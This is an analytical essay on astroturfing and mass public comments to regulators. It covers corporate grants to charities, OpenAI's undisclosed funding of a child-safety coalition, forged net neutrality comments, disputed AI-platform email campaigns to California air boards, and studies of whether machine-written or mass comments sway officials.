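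They do give an example in which a rule's wording changed. Wells Fargo complained that a draft of the Volcker Rule, which restricts speculative trading by banks, would require analyzing trades one at a time. The Black Economic Council, which had recently received a grant from the bank, complained that the rule was too complex. Regulators rewrote the phrase that had caused the concern, but by their account a number of commenters had raised it, so there is no way to tell whether the council's letter, let alone the grant, made the difference.

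### Did the grantees change their minds?

*Hall of Mirrors* offers two explanations for these patterns. The less flattering one is that a charity changes what it tells the agency in return for a company's support. The other is that the company finds a charity that already agrees with it about a coming rule and helps fund it, so that the charity can afford to submit a comment it otherwise could not.

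Bank of America gave $150,000 in 2010 to the Greenlining Institute, which works to improve access to housing and credit for low-income families and minorities. The next year both commented on a rule meant to make mortgage lenders keep some of the risk of their loans. The bank warned that some borrowers would be unable to get a loan. Greenlining objected that a 20% down payment would keep a generation of first-time buyers from owning a home. Bertrand and colleagues don't accuse either of deception, and a group with Greenlining's mission could be expected to object even without the grant.

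Suppose the grant let a charity like this hire someone to read proposed rules. The charity would then comment more often after receiving the money. If the bank had timed the grant for a rule on which the two agreed, the charity's comment would also resemble the bank's more than usual. All the patterns between donors and grantees would appear in the data even though no one had changed their mind.

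Bertrand and colleagues doubt that companies can aim grants so precisely. The wording became more similar even when they compared the same company and charity over time, and even within a fairly narrow set of issues, so the company would have to fund the charity just when a topic of unusual agreement came up. The objection is reasonable, but it relies on the study's least reliable estimates. Companies' lobbyists also follow agencies daily and often know which rules are coming. And a charity might sincerely adopt its donor's view after talking to it more, in which case its comments would look the same as if the donor had bought its support.

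Pediatric dentistry offers a better example of a group that may have changed its position because of funding. After Coca-Cola's foundation gave a national dental association $1 million, the association stopped calling soft drinks "a significant factor" in tooth decay and began describing the evidence as "unclear". The association could have had another reason for the change, and the foundation said the gift had no strings attached.

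In the abstract of their working paper, Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2018) wrote that companies use grants strategically "to induce" grantees to make favorable comments. In the published article, they wrote more cautiously that the grants "may distort policy". Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2020) estimated in a companion paper, *Tax-Exempt Lobbying*, that 6.3% of corporate charitable giving may be politically motivated. If that is roughly right, most grants have no political purpose, and a corporate grant in a charity's accounts is weak evidence of a deal.

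Secret company payments to charities can mislead officials even if no charity changes its position, as in Lyon and Maxwell's model. An agency is misled if it believes that a charity with a small staff thought a rule important enough to spend a month on, when a company that shares the charity's view paid for the work.

### The Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, worked with both an open ally and a poorly disclosed coalition in a 2026 campaign over children's use of AI. In October 2025 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill to restrict children's access to AI chatbots. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that advises families on technology, had co-sponsored the bill. Lobbyists for OpenAI and other technology groups had opposed it, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot Measure*.

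Common Sense then proposed a ballot measure, and OpenAI proposed a rival one. CalMatters (2026) reported that OpenAI's version largely reflected existing law, while the Common Sense version included new bans on children's use of certain AI systems. In January 2026 the two organizations merged their proposals into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act, which would have required companies to give parents more control and to use technology to identify young users.

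OpenAI and Common Sense Media both announced the deal. Common Sense Media (2026) said it had written the merged measure and called it "the most comprehensive youth AI safety effort in the nation". Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, had run Airbnb's policy team when it was organizing hosts. He told KQED that the partnership had great appeal for OpenAI because of Common Sense's credibility with voters, lawmakers and parents.

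Other advocates, from groups working on child safety and technology, expressed concerns about the measure in a letter to the chairs of four legislative committees, published by Common Cause (2026). In March EPIC (2026), a privacy organization, joined a letter asking OpenAI to withdraw the measure. EPIC argued that its protections were too narrow and that it would limit families' ability to sue. By then the partners had put the ballot campaign on hold and were turning to the legislature.

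The scandal was over hidden funding, not the open partnership. On April 1 the San Francisco Standard reported that OpenAI was the only funder of the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition, and that child-safety organizations had joined without knowing this. *OpenAI Built a Child Safety Coalition Around Rules It Stands to Profit From* (Zukas, 2026) gives the fullest summary. Three OpenAI lawyers had set up the coalition as a political committee on January 8, the day before the deal with Common Sense became public. OpenAI had pledged $10 million to the campaign for the act, a figure IBTimes UK attributes to the Wall Street Journal in *OpenAI Pledged $10 Million in Secret Funding*. By comparison, OpenAI spent about $3 million on lobbying in all of 2025, according to Wilkins's *Nonprofit Research Groups Disturbed to Learn That OpenAI Has Secretly Been Funding Their Work*.

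In February the coalition emailed child-safety groups, describing the initiative as "sponsored by Common Sense". OpenAI's name appeared only in the legally required fine print of an attached flyer. In March the coalition emailed groups to ask them to endorse "core policy principles for AI child safety", this time without the fine print. The coalition's homepage and membership page did not mention OpenAI either. The emails also listed members of the state assembly as collaborators, but their offices told the Standard that they had not discussed any bill with the coalition.

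Zukas writes for a VPN company, which also has a stake in the subject because people can use VPNs to get around age checks. But Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI* gives the same account, based on the Standard's reporting.

The coalition listed 14 member organizations when it went public on March 17. Two resigned after learning who was funding it, and another learned this only when the Standard called. One nonprofit leader called finding out "a very grimy feeling". Josh Golin, the head of the children's advocacy group Fairplay, declined to join after discovering OpenAI's role. He said he didn't want OpenAI "to write their own rules" for its dealings with children. OpenAI had not publicly responded to requests for comment when IBTimes UK published its article.

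OpenAI disclosed its role to the state. Its *Statement of Members* (2026), a form that one of its companies signed on January 22, includes the words "sponsored by OpenAI" in the committee's name. Anyone who knew to look in California's campaign records could have found the link, but the people who got the emails had no particular reason to look, and the emails listed another sponsor. Tom Lyon, who co-wrote the model of secret payments, reviewed the coalition's website and told the Standard that it met the "classic definition of astroturfing". That seems right for the website and the March emails, despite the disclosure to the state.

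Wilkins' headline claims more than the evidence supports, since OpenAI's money reportedly went to the coalition and not to the groups it recruited. Nobody has shown that OpenAI bought the groups' opinions. The groups were independent and lent their names without knowing about the funding, and at least two would have refused if they had known. A legislator who saw the membership page could easily have thought that 14 groups had come together on their own.

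The legislator might also have misjudged what the members supported. The March principles were so broad that few people who work on child safety would have objected to them. But OpenAI wanted the legislature to adopt the ballot measure's framework, including the parts that EPIC thought would protect the company from lawsuits. A group could agree with every principle and still oppose that framework. Uber's form letters had bundled requests in a similar way.

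This case concerned a ballot measure and then state legislation, so there was no agency docket and no official had a duty to consider or answer the coalition members' views. It is still relevant to public comment because organizers recruit for a joint letter to an agency in much the same way, with an email, a few agreeable principles and a request for a logo. OpenAI's role would have been harder to find in a federal docket. California's election rules required the committee's name and flyer to identify its sponsor, but federal rulemaking law does not require commenters to disclose a sponsor.

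OpenAI has also lobbied on the subject under its own name. In August 2026 it wrote to Governor Newsom in support of SB 1119, a related bill, and cited its work on the ballot measure.

### Does funding make a group dependent?

People often dismiss an ally's comment on the grounds that a group funded by a company isn't independent, so its comment adds nothing to the company's own. This reasoning holds for the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition itself, because OpenAI's lawyers created it and there was no earlier organization with views of its own. It doesn't apply to the coalition's members if they received no money.

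MADD would have reason to support robotaxis even without a grant, because it has campaigned against drunk driving since 1980 and a self-driving car can take a drunk person home. Waymo has publicly named MADD as a partner since 2017, when the company began a campaign to explain self-driving cars to the public. A councilor would still want to know what the partnership involves, since "partner" can mean anything from a shared logo to a large annual gift. Even if MADD is completely independent, its testimony is useful only on subjects it knows, and it has no special knowledge of whether a stalled robotaxi will block an ambulance.

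The American Council of the Blind has also partnered openly with Waymo, and blind people wanted to travel without depending on a driver long before Waymo existed. But when San Francisco challenged the robotaxi expansion in 2023, it cited letters from groups including the council's California affiliate, so an official can't assume the national body speaks for every group under it. Support other than cash is also worth asking about. The National Federation of the Blind, the other large blind organization, whose California president sent members a script for the hearing on the expansion, offered them early rides.

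A group can also oppose a company that funds it. Uber and the Machinists union created the Independent Drivers Guild by agreement in 2016 to represent ride-hailing drivers in New York, and Uber has helped fund it. Critics call it a company union, but it campaigned for tipping in the app, which Uber had long resisted, and for the minimum pay rules that Uber lobbied against in 2018. It has since opposed robotaxis, although Uber offers rides in Waymo's cars in other cities.

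That record is evidence, though not conclusive, against any simple claim that Uber controls what the Guild says. Under the original agreement the Guild promised not to campaign for drivers to become employees, which was probably the change Uber feared most, so officials could not infer from its silence on that question what drivers wanted. The Guild's opposition to robotaxis also harms Uber less than it appears to. Uber sells rides in Waymo's cars in some places and competes with Waymo in others, so a delay in New York might suit it well. The Guild's members have an obvious reason of their own to fear driverless cars, and that is the most likely explanation for its position. Its record on employment status is a better test of how independent the Guild is than its testimony about robotaxis.

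Chamber of Progress is a technology policy group founded by a former Google lobbyist. It describes its politics as center-left and supports robotaxis among many other causes. Technology companies fund it, and its corporate partners have included Google, Amazon and Waymo. The group lists its partners on its website and says they have no vote or veto over its positions. Even if that is true, a group that kept opposing its partners' main interests would presumably lose them, so officials have little reason to treat its support for a company as independent.

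An industry-funded group's comments can still be useful when they make factual or legal points that an agency can check. The funding matters when someone cites the group as evidence that people outside the industry agree. A reader might mistake Chamber of Progress for a civic association, but could quickly learn of its industry funding from its website. The Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition's website did not disclose its funding in March 2026.

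## False names and machine-written comments

The child-safety groups that joined OpenAI's coalition knew they were lending it their names. Some campaigns file comments in people's names without asking them, even though those people have never heard of the proposal. Others get permission but have software write the message. News coverage tends to call both kinds of comment "fake" or "AI-generated", though only using people's names without permission is necessarily dishonest.

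Whether the named person agreed is a matter of consent, and a comment filed without it is malattributed. Whether software wrote the words is a matter of authorship, and a comment it wrote is computer-generated. The two can combine in four ways:

- A person wrote the words and the sender agreed. Most of the postcards that the Forest Service received about its Roadless Rule were presumably like this.
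- Software wrote the words and the sender agreed. A resident answers a few questions about her heating bill, a program turns her answers into a letter, and she reads it and presses send.
- A person wrote the words and the named sender did not agree. The forged letters against the 2009 climate bill are an example.
- Software wrote the words and nobody agreed. The best-documented case is a student's 2019 test on a Medicaid proposal, described below.

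A comment filed without the named person's consent is worthless as evidence of that person's opinion, but a machine-written comment may still be useful. If the resident with the heating bill read her machine-written letter and meant it, her council member learned at least as much from it as from a form letter. A tool that detects machine-written text would flag her letter but miss the 2009 forgeries, which people wrote.

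### Twenty-two million comments on net neutrality

The largest known case of false names predates chatbots and is mostly about whether people consented to the use of their names. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed to repeal Obama-era rules on net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike. The rules barred providers from slowing or blocking websites, or charging companies more for faster speeds. The FCC received more than 22 million comments on the proposal.

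New York's attorney general, Letitia James, reported in May 2021 that nearly 18 million of the comments the Federal Communications Commission received in 2017 on repealing net neutrality rules were fake (as cited in Arbel, 2021). Some of the fake comments supported the repeal and others opposed it.

Broadband for America, an industry group that supported repeal, spent $4.2 million on a campaign that produced more than 8.5 million of the fake comments, according to The Republic's *NY AG*. That is about 50 cents per comment, compared with the $60 that Entergy's recruiters in New Orleans paid for one person in an orange T-shirt.

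Much of the work went to lead generators, marketing companies that collect people's contact details by offering rewards such as gift cards and prize draws. They were supposed to get visitors to sign a comment supporting repeal. In a statement carried by WBFO (2021), James said that they lured people with "freebies" and ended up "co-opting their identities and fabricating responses".

Three of these contractors, Fluent, Opt-Intelligence and React2Media, agreed to pay $4.4 million, according to Next TV's *New York AG Report Slams Broadband Net Neutrality Campaign*. Three more settled with James's office in 2023 for $615,000. The broadband companies paid nothing in these settlements, because investigators found no evidence that they directly knew of the fraud.

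The New Orleans investigators found something similar about Entergy, and the defense is just as incomplete here, because the industry also hid its role. The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality* quotes James's office calling the effort "a secret campaign" that passed off industry-directed comments as "genuine, unpaid public support".

On the other side, a 19-year-old college student in California filed about 7.7 million comments in favor of keeping the rules. He had no industry budget, so in 2017 someone who could program could already flood a federal docket at almost no cost. Government Technology's *How many 2017 public comments on net neutrality were fake?* attributes the remaining fakes to unknown sources.

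The fake comments were split almost evenly, with about 9.3 million for the rules and 8.5 million against. But they outnumbered the real comments by about four to one, so nobody could have learned much about public opinion from the total.

The FCC did little about them at the time. James's predecessor, Eric Schneiderman, had been investigating for six months by late November 2017. Pullen (2017) reported that the FCC had not answered several of Schneiderman's requests for details, and that he had put up a website where people could search the docket for their own names. Two weeks later the FCC repealed the rules by three votes to two. In its order, the FCC said it had not relied on comments without substance, or on the many near-identical ones that only took a side.

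That was a defensible reading of its legal duty. It also meant that sincere people who wrote only to say yes or no got the same treatment as invented ones.

James's office could put a number on the fraud because it could make companies hand over their emails, invoices and data, so it didn't need to depend on what millions of people remembered about a web form. BuzzFeed News' *A New Report Details A "Secret Campaign"* notes that the findings echoed the outlet's own 2019 investigation. Nobody has yet made a similar count from company records in the California cases that follow.

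### The gas heater rules in Southern California

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. In 2025 its board considered two rules on gas furnaces and water heaters. The rules would have set sales targets for electric heat pumps, rising from 30% in 2027 to 90% by 2036, and put a fee of $50 to $500 on gas appliances, but people could still have bought a gas heater. The district estimated that the rules would prevent about 2,500 early deaths (Takemura, *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*, Canary Media).

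On June 6, 2025, the board rejected the rules by seven votes to five. It had received more than 20,000 emails against them. Most items on its agenda draw fewer than ten comments.

In February 2026 the Los Angeles Times traced the emails to CiviClick, a Washington company that bills itself as "the first and best AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". The story also appears in Government Technology as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had hired CiviClick. Two months after the vote, he boasted in a sponsored trade magazine article that the platform "made the ultimate difference".

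Klink did not answer the newspaper's questions about who paid him or how much. He is a partner in a lobbying firm whose more than 100 clients include the parent company of Southern California Gas. The gas company openly opposed the rules. These facts are a good reason to ask whether the gas company paid for the emails, but they don't show that it did.

District staff were also suspicious of the senders. Several messages came from one CiviClick address but carried different people's names. Another message thanked Wayne Nastri, the district's executive officer, for opposing a rule that his staff had written.

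Neither oddity proves forgery. A company that sends mail for its users might send it all from one address, and someone who clicks through a form without reading it might not notice whom the comment thanks. So the staff contacted 172 of the people named on the comments and asked whether they had sent them or let someone else do so. Of the five who replied, two said yes and three said they knew nothing about the comments.

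### What five replies can show

Three out of five is 60%, and 60% of 20,000 is 12,000 forged emails. Nobody should use that figure.

Suppose first that the five people who replied were a random draw from everyone named on the emails. The exact 95% confidence interval for the share who would disown their message then runs from about 15% to 95%, or from 3,000 emails to 19,000. If the true share were about 15%, three or more denials in five replies would turn up just 2.5% of the time, and if it were about 95%, three or fewer would be equally rare.

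Even the low end would be serious, though the Government Accountability Office's survey found rates of denial as high as 30% at federal agencies.

However, the five people who replied were not a random sample, and the interval doesn't account for that. The other 167 didn't answer, so the number of the 172 who would deny sending their message could be anything from 3 to 170. Someone who learns that a stranger has used her name has a strong reason to write back, which would raise the share of denials among the replies. But she might also mistake the agency's message for a scam and delete it, which would lower that share. Some people who deny sending a message may have sent it by pressing a button months earlier and forgotten.

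A campaigner from the Sierra Club, which supported the rules, also tried to contact people on the list. The four he reached all said they had not sent anything, according to QOSHE's *Does the public comment system have an AI problem?* (2026), a repost of a Fast Company article. Combining these with the district's five to report seven out of nine would be a mistake, because the campaigner wanted a particular answer and people who felt wronged had more reason to talk to him.

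Seven denials are enough to justify an investigation, but they don't show whether forgery was occasional or the whole method. A hundred replies from a random sample, split the same way, would narrow the interval to roughly 50% to 70%. Nastri told the board in March 2026 that the district was considering a more "aggressive" check. CiviClick's records of who clicked what, and when, would probably answer more questions than any survey.

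### What CiviClick says, and who is investigating

CiviClick denies sending any email without consent. Takemura reports that its chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, also denies that the company used AI in this campaign, though he confirms that it offers clients AI tools for personalizing messages. He says the company got the 20,000 messages by contacting more than half a million people in the region from its database of advocates, through several channels. That is about one message for every 25 people contacted. A campaign could plausibly get that response rate honestly, especially on an issue that affects people as directly as the price of a water heater.

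No public evidence contradicts Clevinger's denial about AI. The Los Angeles Times wrote that it was unclear how the campaign had used AI, despite the headline Government Technology gave the story. Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* reports that the district's staff examined language patterns and metadata and found the emails suspect, but did not conclude that AI had written them. Dylan Plummer of the Sierra Club told Takemura that he was "highly skeptical" of the denial. He may be right, but his side's complaint doesn't depend on whether AI was used, because using someone's name without permission is just as bad when the comment comes from a template.

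CiviClick's denial on consent is harder to accept in full. Besides the seven people in California, people in North Carolina made similar complaints about emails the company's platform produced in support of a gas pipeline. Two county commissioners there replied to constituents who had sent nothing and didn't know what the commissioners were talking about.

Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026) reports that twenty-two state and local officials asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and four district attorneys to investigate. No formal investigation had begun by mid-March 2026, and none seems to have become public since.

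A coalition of groups that backed the rules has built a search page, Public Comment Search's *Was an AI-generated public comment filed in your name?*, much as Schneiderman did in 2017. Most of the comments in its database arrived in bulk from two firms, CiviClick and Swing Strategies of Sacramento. The page may turn up more people who object, but it can't be used to estimate what share of the people named would object, because those who remember sending a comment have little reason to look themselves up.

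It is also unclear how much the emails affected the vote. Agency insiders told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly had an influence, and Klink says the same. But Klink sells campaigns of this kind, and supporters of the rules would rather blame their loss on fraud than on public opinion. The board had other reasons to hesitate, since almost 40 local governments opposed the rules, by Klink's count, and a federal prosecutor had threatened to challenge any ban or penalty on gas appliances.

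About 250 people also took part in the meeting itself. Evan George of UCLA's law school watched it online for hours. In Legal Planet's *A.I. Pollution in the Air — and the Public Comments* (2026), he recalls speakers on both sides, all of them real people as far as he could tell. Many board members cited concerned citizens when they explained their votes. One who voted no said some constituents were "ready to run him out of town". He could have heard from them at the meeting, by email or at his local supermarket.

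### Eighty-five emails in the Bay Area

The evidence of forgery is stronger in a much smaller case from Northern California. The Bay Area's air district has been considering when to enforce a rule that would phase out gas water heaters in 2.8 million homes. Its board members received emails asking for more study of the economic effects of the district's rules. The emails came through Speak4, another platform that advertises its use of AI. The Energy and Policy Institute, which monitors utilities and fossil fuel companies, obtained 85 of them through a public records request.

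The San Francisco Chronicle then confirmed that at least ten had been sent without the named person's consent. *Advocates Call for Investigation into AI Campaign that Used Residents' Identities* (2026), a Sierra Club press release reprinted by CleanTechnica, quotes Anthony Clewis of San Pablo from the Chronicle's story: "This was forged. I never wrote the letter."

Ten out of 85 is 12%, and that is a minimum, because a reporter can only count the people who answer. The other 75 may have agreed, forgotten or never picked up the phone. Advocates and some later coverage treat all 85 as fake.

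The emails also went straight to board members instead of into a public file, so Clewis could not have found his name without the records request.

More is known about the funding here than in Los Angeles. The campaign ran under the name Common Sense Coalition, which is unrelated to Common Sense Media. The Bay Area Council, a business group whose members include Chevron, was behind the campaign and paid the software company. Green (2026) reports in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* that Chevron gave the Council about $150,000 in the second quarter of 2026.

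Chevron's payment, made between April and June, came after the 85 emails, which were in the news by March. The payment might have supported the Council's later lobbying on the same subject, or something else. The Council did not answer when Green asked what the money was for. That spring, district staff recommended that the board delay the rule for a year, and the Council claimed a victory.

As in Los Angeles, nobody has shown that AI wrote the emails. Both cases mainly document an older problem, the use of false names, though they became famous as stories about AI.

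### Two tests of machine-written letters

There is good evidence that software can write convincing letters to officials, but it comes from experiments. Max Weiss, then a Harvard undergraduate, ran the first in October 2019. The federal government was taking online comments on Idaho's request to change its Medicaid program, which pays for health care for people on low incomes. *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites Cannot Be Distinguished from Human Submissions* (2019) describes how Weiss wrote comments on the proposal with GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, and submitted them with a program.

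He stopped at 1,001 comments, 55% of the 1,810 the site had received, then told the agency and withdrew them. Many were on topic and discussed how many people would lose coverage, what the change would cost, and invented personal experiences.

Weiss then asked 108 people, recruited online, to tell his comments from real ones. After practicing on easier examples, they were right 49.6% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed at random. Medicaid officials might have noticed errors about the program, but officials with many comments to read wouldn't usually be looking for machine-written ones.

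In *The Potential Impact of Emerging Technologies on Democratic Representation* (2023), Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner of Cornell University report a 2020 experiment in which they sent more than 30,000 emails to over 7,000 state legislators. Each email took a side on one of six issues, such as gun control, policing or taxes. Students wrote some of the emails, and GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, wrote the rest. The researchers assigned them to legislators at random.

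The experiment measured whether legislators' offices replied. If staff could spot machine-written letters and thought them a waste of time, those letters should have got far fewer replies. On three of the issues, machine-written and human-written letters did about equally well. On the other three, the machine-written letters got fewer replies, but only by around two percentage points. However, many offices answer almost any polite letter, and the experiment didn't measure whether anyone changed a vote.

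Both models are primitive by 2026 standards, so the results are best read as a minimum. Nobody seems to have repeated either experiment with a current model. The nearest recent evidence comes from a task that is harder for the program, because the judges can ask it questions. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had people chat for five minutes with a person and a program at once, and then say which was the person. When GPT-4.5 was told to play a particular sort of human, the judges picked it over the real person 73% of the time. Staff in a legislator's office can't question a letter, so it would be very surprising if they could now do better than guess.

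### When every letter is different

Officials have long relied on repetition to tell when mail was part of an organized campaign. In *Grassroots' Bot Campaigns are Coming*, written just after the New York report came out, the political scientist Henry Farrell and the security expert Bruce Schneier argue that investigators caught the net neutrality fraud because it was relatively crude. They worried that AI would produce genuine-seeming comments at the same scale.

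Davies Communications had to pay staff to make its letters look unconnected. Software has removed most of that cost, so different wording no longer shows that the senders wrote independently.

The harm depends on who is reading the comments. An agency lawyer still has to answer each argument only once. Finding the arguments takes longer when the wording varies, but software can also help with the reading. In 2026, a columnist for Santa Monica Next used AI to sort through 250 comments to a local government and find those that departed from organized templates. The columnist added that the same technology could have written the comments.

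That sorting works only if letters that depart from the template come from real people with something to add. Machine-written letters are a bigger problem for elected officials, who take effort as a sign that the sender cares. Christopher Cabaldon, the California state senator behind SB 1159, a bill on AI and public comment, told Planning Magazine that the system depends on "some friction, some effort". He asked how a mayor or senator would know what matters to the public if AI brings that effort to zero.

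The same help is valuable to people who mean what they say. Someone who struggles to write in English, or who gets home from work at nine, may have a good point about a bus route but no practical way to present it so that an official will read it. Companies have always had staff to do this. Many people already use AI when they write to the government. Weixin Liang, Yaohui Zhang and colleagues studied complaints about banks and lenders sent to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal agency, in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (2025). From statistical traces in the text, they estimated that AI had written or revised about 18% of it by late 2024. The share was slightly higher in areas where fewer people have degrees.

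These people had a dispute with a bank and wanted their money back, so few would doubt they were sincere. An agency that rejected machine-written text would have rejected many of their submissions.

A company's tool that helps its supporters write comments is a harder case. According to QOSHE, CiviClick's tool asks the user about the issue, such as how a tax increase would affect their household budget, and turns the answer into a tailored email. If the answer is true, the official learns something about a real household that a form letter would not include.

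A company whose software interviews people and writes their comments still chooses the questions. Someone asked only about her budget will write about her budget, even if she also has a child with asthma and would have mentioned it unprompted. A thousand of these letters would make it look as if each person had thought of costs first. The software could keep everyone closer to the client's message than Uber's editable letters seem to have done, while making the letters look more personal. It may also add a detail that the user never gave, and a tired user may not notice before sending the letter.

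Machine-written comments also hurt honest campaigns. Plummer told Planning Magazine that the more AI comments agencies receive, "the less credible all comments in general will become". His own organization depends on getting large numbers of people to write in. Officials who dislike the comments they receive can now publicly question whether any are real, and people who wrote their own have no easy way to prove it.

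## Whether large numbers of comments change decisions

Even if every comment in a campaign is genuine, 20,000 of them may not achieve more than one well-argued letter. People who say that comments "work" can mean that the agency mentions them in its published response, that it changes the rule in the direction the commenters want, or that the comments alarm or encourage elected officials, who then put pressure on the agency.

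An agency can mention a comment without acting on it. Love (2026) tracked the text of 854 federal rules, and found that about two-thirds of agencies' citations of comments came with no corresponding change to the rule, according to Fan and Yao (2026), in *Who Gets Heeded?*

Most of the research covers federal agencies, and much of it covers only the EPA. The EPA uses software to find near-identical comments, then posts one example with a count and labels the set a mass comment campaign. Researchers can therefore see the campaigns much as EPA officials do.

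### Who sends mass comments to federal agencies

The political scientist Devin Judge-Lord traced comments posted to Regulations.gov between 2005 and 2020 back to their organizers. In *Public Pressure*, a chapter of his dissertation, he describes searching for ten-word phrases that many comments shared. He and his assistants then worked out which organization had supplied the text.

Ten groups mobilized 44% of the comments. Nine were environmental groups, led by the Natural Resources Defense Council and the Sierra Club, and the tenth was CREDO, a general progressive group. The top 100 organizations accounted for about three-quarters of the comments.

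Businesses lobby agencies constantly but rarely through mass comment campaigns. The American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's trade association, lobbied on 399 rules and ran a mass campaign in its own name on only three, though it also sponsored some through front groups. One large exception was the payday lender Axcess Financial, which produced almost 700,000 comments on a single rule, some of them handwritten. Its campaign may be the closest federal parallel to Uber's appeals to its riders.

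Rachel Potter, another political scientist, found a similar imbalance at the EPA. In Brookings' *More than spam?*, she counted campaigns on 359 proposals from 2007 to 2014. Advocacy groups ran three and a half times as many campaigns as industry, and theirs were more than twice as large on average. Industry campaigns were much less likely to name their sponsor, but 45% of them mentioned a specific part of the rule, compared with 25% of advocacy campaigns.

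Judge-Lord's explanation is that an advocacy group benefits even from a failed campaign, because it finds new members and donors and shows existing ones that it is fighting. A company has little use for a list of people who wrote to the EPA, so it will usually pay for a campaign only if it expects to win.

Technology companies hardly feature in this research. A table in Prasad's *Are Agencies Responsive to Mass Comment Campaigns* lists 97 comment campaigns directed at the EPA from agriculture, 89 from the energy sector and only 12 from all other industries. The findings below are mostly about environmental groups and may not apply to a company with millions of app users or to the dockets on AI.

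### How the EPA treated a thousand campaigns

In *Lost in the flood?*, Balla, Beck and colleagues (2022) compared 1,049 campaigns during 22 EPA rulemakings between 2012 and 2017 with comments sent outside campaigns. The EPA cited campaigns at lower rates than other comments. Its final rules generally did not match the changes commenters asked for, and the mismatch was greater for campaigns.

GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Are Agencies Responsive To Mass Comment Campaigns?* (2019) gives more detailed figures from an earlier version, which covered 21 rules. The researchers compared 720 campaigns with 417 comments from companies and other organizations. They looked up each one in the document where the EPA responds to comments, and then checked whether the final rule differed from the proposal in the ways the commenter wanted. They coded five features of each rule:

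- which businesses or other entities it covered
- which substances it covered
- the outcomes it required, such as a pollution level
- the dates by which people had to comply
- the monitoring and reporting it required

| | Campaigns | Organizations' own comments |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged by the EPA | 81% | 79% |
| Average number of references | 3 | 14 |
| Requests consistent with the changes made | 26% | 42% |

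The EPA acknowledged nearly everyone but referred to organizations' own comments almost five times as often as to campaigns. Balla (2020) explained in *Fake It Till They Make It*, testimony to a House subcommittee, that the agency usually gives a campaign one brief, collective response. It answers each argument in a longer comment separately, so a comment with ten arguments gets about ten references. Campaign messages averaged 223 words, and many only stated a position.

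The number of people who signed a message has no obvious role in this process. Campaigns were also typically fairly small. Half had about 400 comments or fewer, though a few very large ones raised the average to 10,487.

The last row of the table is harder to interpret. Eighteen of the 21 rules became stricter in some ways and looser in others, so some requests would have matched a change by luck. Campaigns that want the agency to leave its proposal alone are also hard to score, and Potter found that 57% of EPA campaigns supported the agency's position. A conference version of *Lost in the Flood?* acknowledged that its data could not give definitive evidence of direct influence.

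In *Policy Influence*, another chapter of his dissertation, Judge-Lord raises a more basic objection to comparing form letters with technical comments. Both can come from the same organization, such as the Sierra Club, whose digital team and lawyers want the same thing. An agency might cite only the lawyers' comment and still take it more seriously because half a million people were behind it. He argues that researchers should instead ask whether a coalition does better with a campaign than without one.

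### Do coalitions with campaigns win more often?

To test whether large numbers of comments change decisions, Judge-Lord took a random sample of 31 proposed rules that had drawn a mass comment campaign. He added 45 rules that had drawn no such campaign but on which the same organizations had commented. Research assistants read what each organization had asked for, compared the draft with the final rule, and scored the result from −2, if the rule had moved the opposite way, to 2, if the organization had got most of what it wanted. He grouped the organizations into 256 coalitions, 102 of which were single organizations.

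The best predictor of whether a coalition won was whether it supported the agency's proposal. Supporters scored about 1.5 points higher than opponents, which is unsurprising because agencies often finalize rules much as they proposed them.

Campaigns made no clear difference. Coalitions pursuing private interests, most of them led by businesses, scored about 0.45 points higher in one model when they had a campaign, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no benefit. Only 11 of these coalitions ran a campaign. Public interest coalitions scored about a point lower when they had a campaign, and results varied with how Judge-Lord set up the model.

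Public interest campaigns probably do poorly because advocacy groups campaign hard when they expect to lose, not because letters from the public make agencies less sympathetic. When Judge-Lord compared each organization's results across different rules, the poor results for these campaigns came mainly from the Trump administration. Environmental groups had little hope of stopping many of that administration's rules, but they had strong reasons to show they were trying.

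The number of organizations in a coalition was a better predictor than the number of letters in most of his models, but the link disappeared when he compared each organization only with itself. In the Niskanen Center interview *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy*, Maraam Dwidar reports that agencies are especially likely to change rules for coalitions of diverse organizations. A company with a fixed budget might therefore do better to recruit a few unlikely allies than to collect another 10,000 signatures.

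### Pressure through Congress

Judge-Lord also describes a case where the number of comments probably did matter. In the early 2000s, officials at the Federal Trade Commission wanted to let people opt out of telemarketing calls. They expected the telemarketing industry's allies in Congress to block the rule. The Consumer Federation of America and other groups encouraged people to comment, and thousands of supportive comments arrived. Officials told Judge-Lord that the response "scared off" the members of Congress the industry was relying on. The next year Congress passed a law confirming the agency's authority to run the Do Not Call list.

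Earlier, however, Congress had forced the same commission to back down on proposed rules for funeral homes and used cars. The proposals had angered both trades, whose members were numerous and influential in lawmakers' home districts.

Officials can also use comment totals to defend their decisions politically. Potter quotes an EPA official who told a House committee in 2011 that a clean air rule had "tremendous public support," citing more than 800,000 comments. About two-thirds of those comments came from organized campaigns. In 2017 President Trump cited opposition from farmers and ranchers when he began repealing an Obama-era water rule, which 47 campaigns had opposed. Both speakers already held the view that the comments supported, so the comments may have helped to defend the decisions without causing them.

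Judge-Lord's statistics only weakly support the idea that campaigns usually work through Congress. Rules with more mass comments tended to get more letters from members of Congress, but the correlation was only 0.24 (1 would be perfect), and news coverage could have prompted both the comments and the letters.

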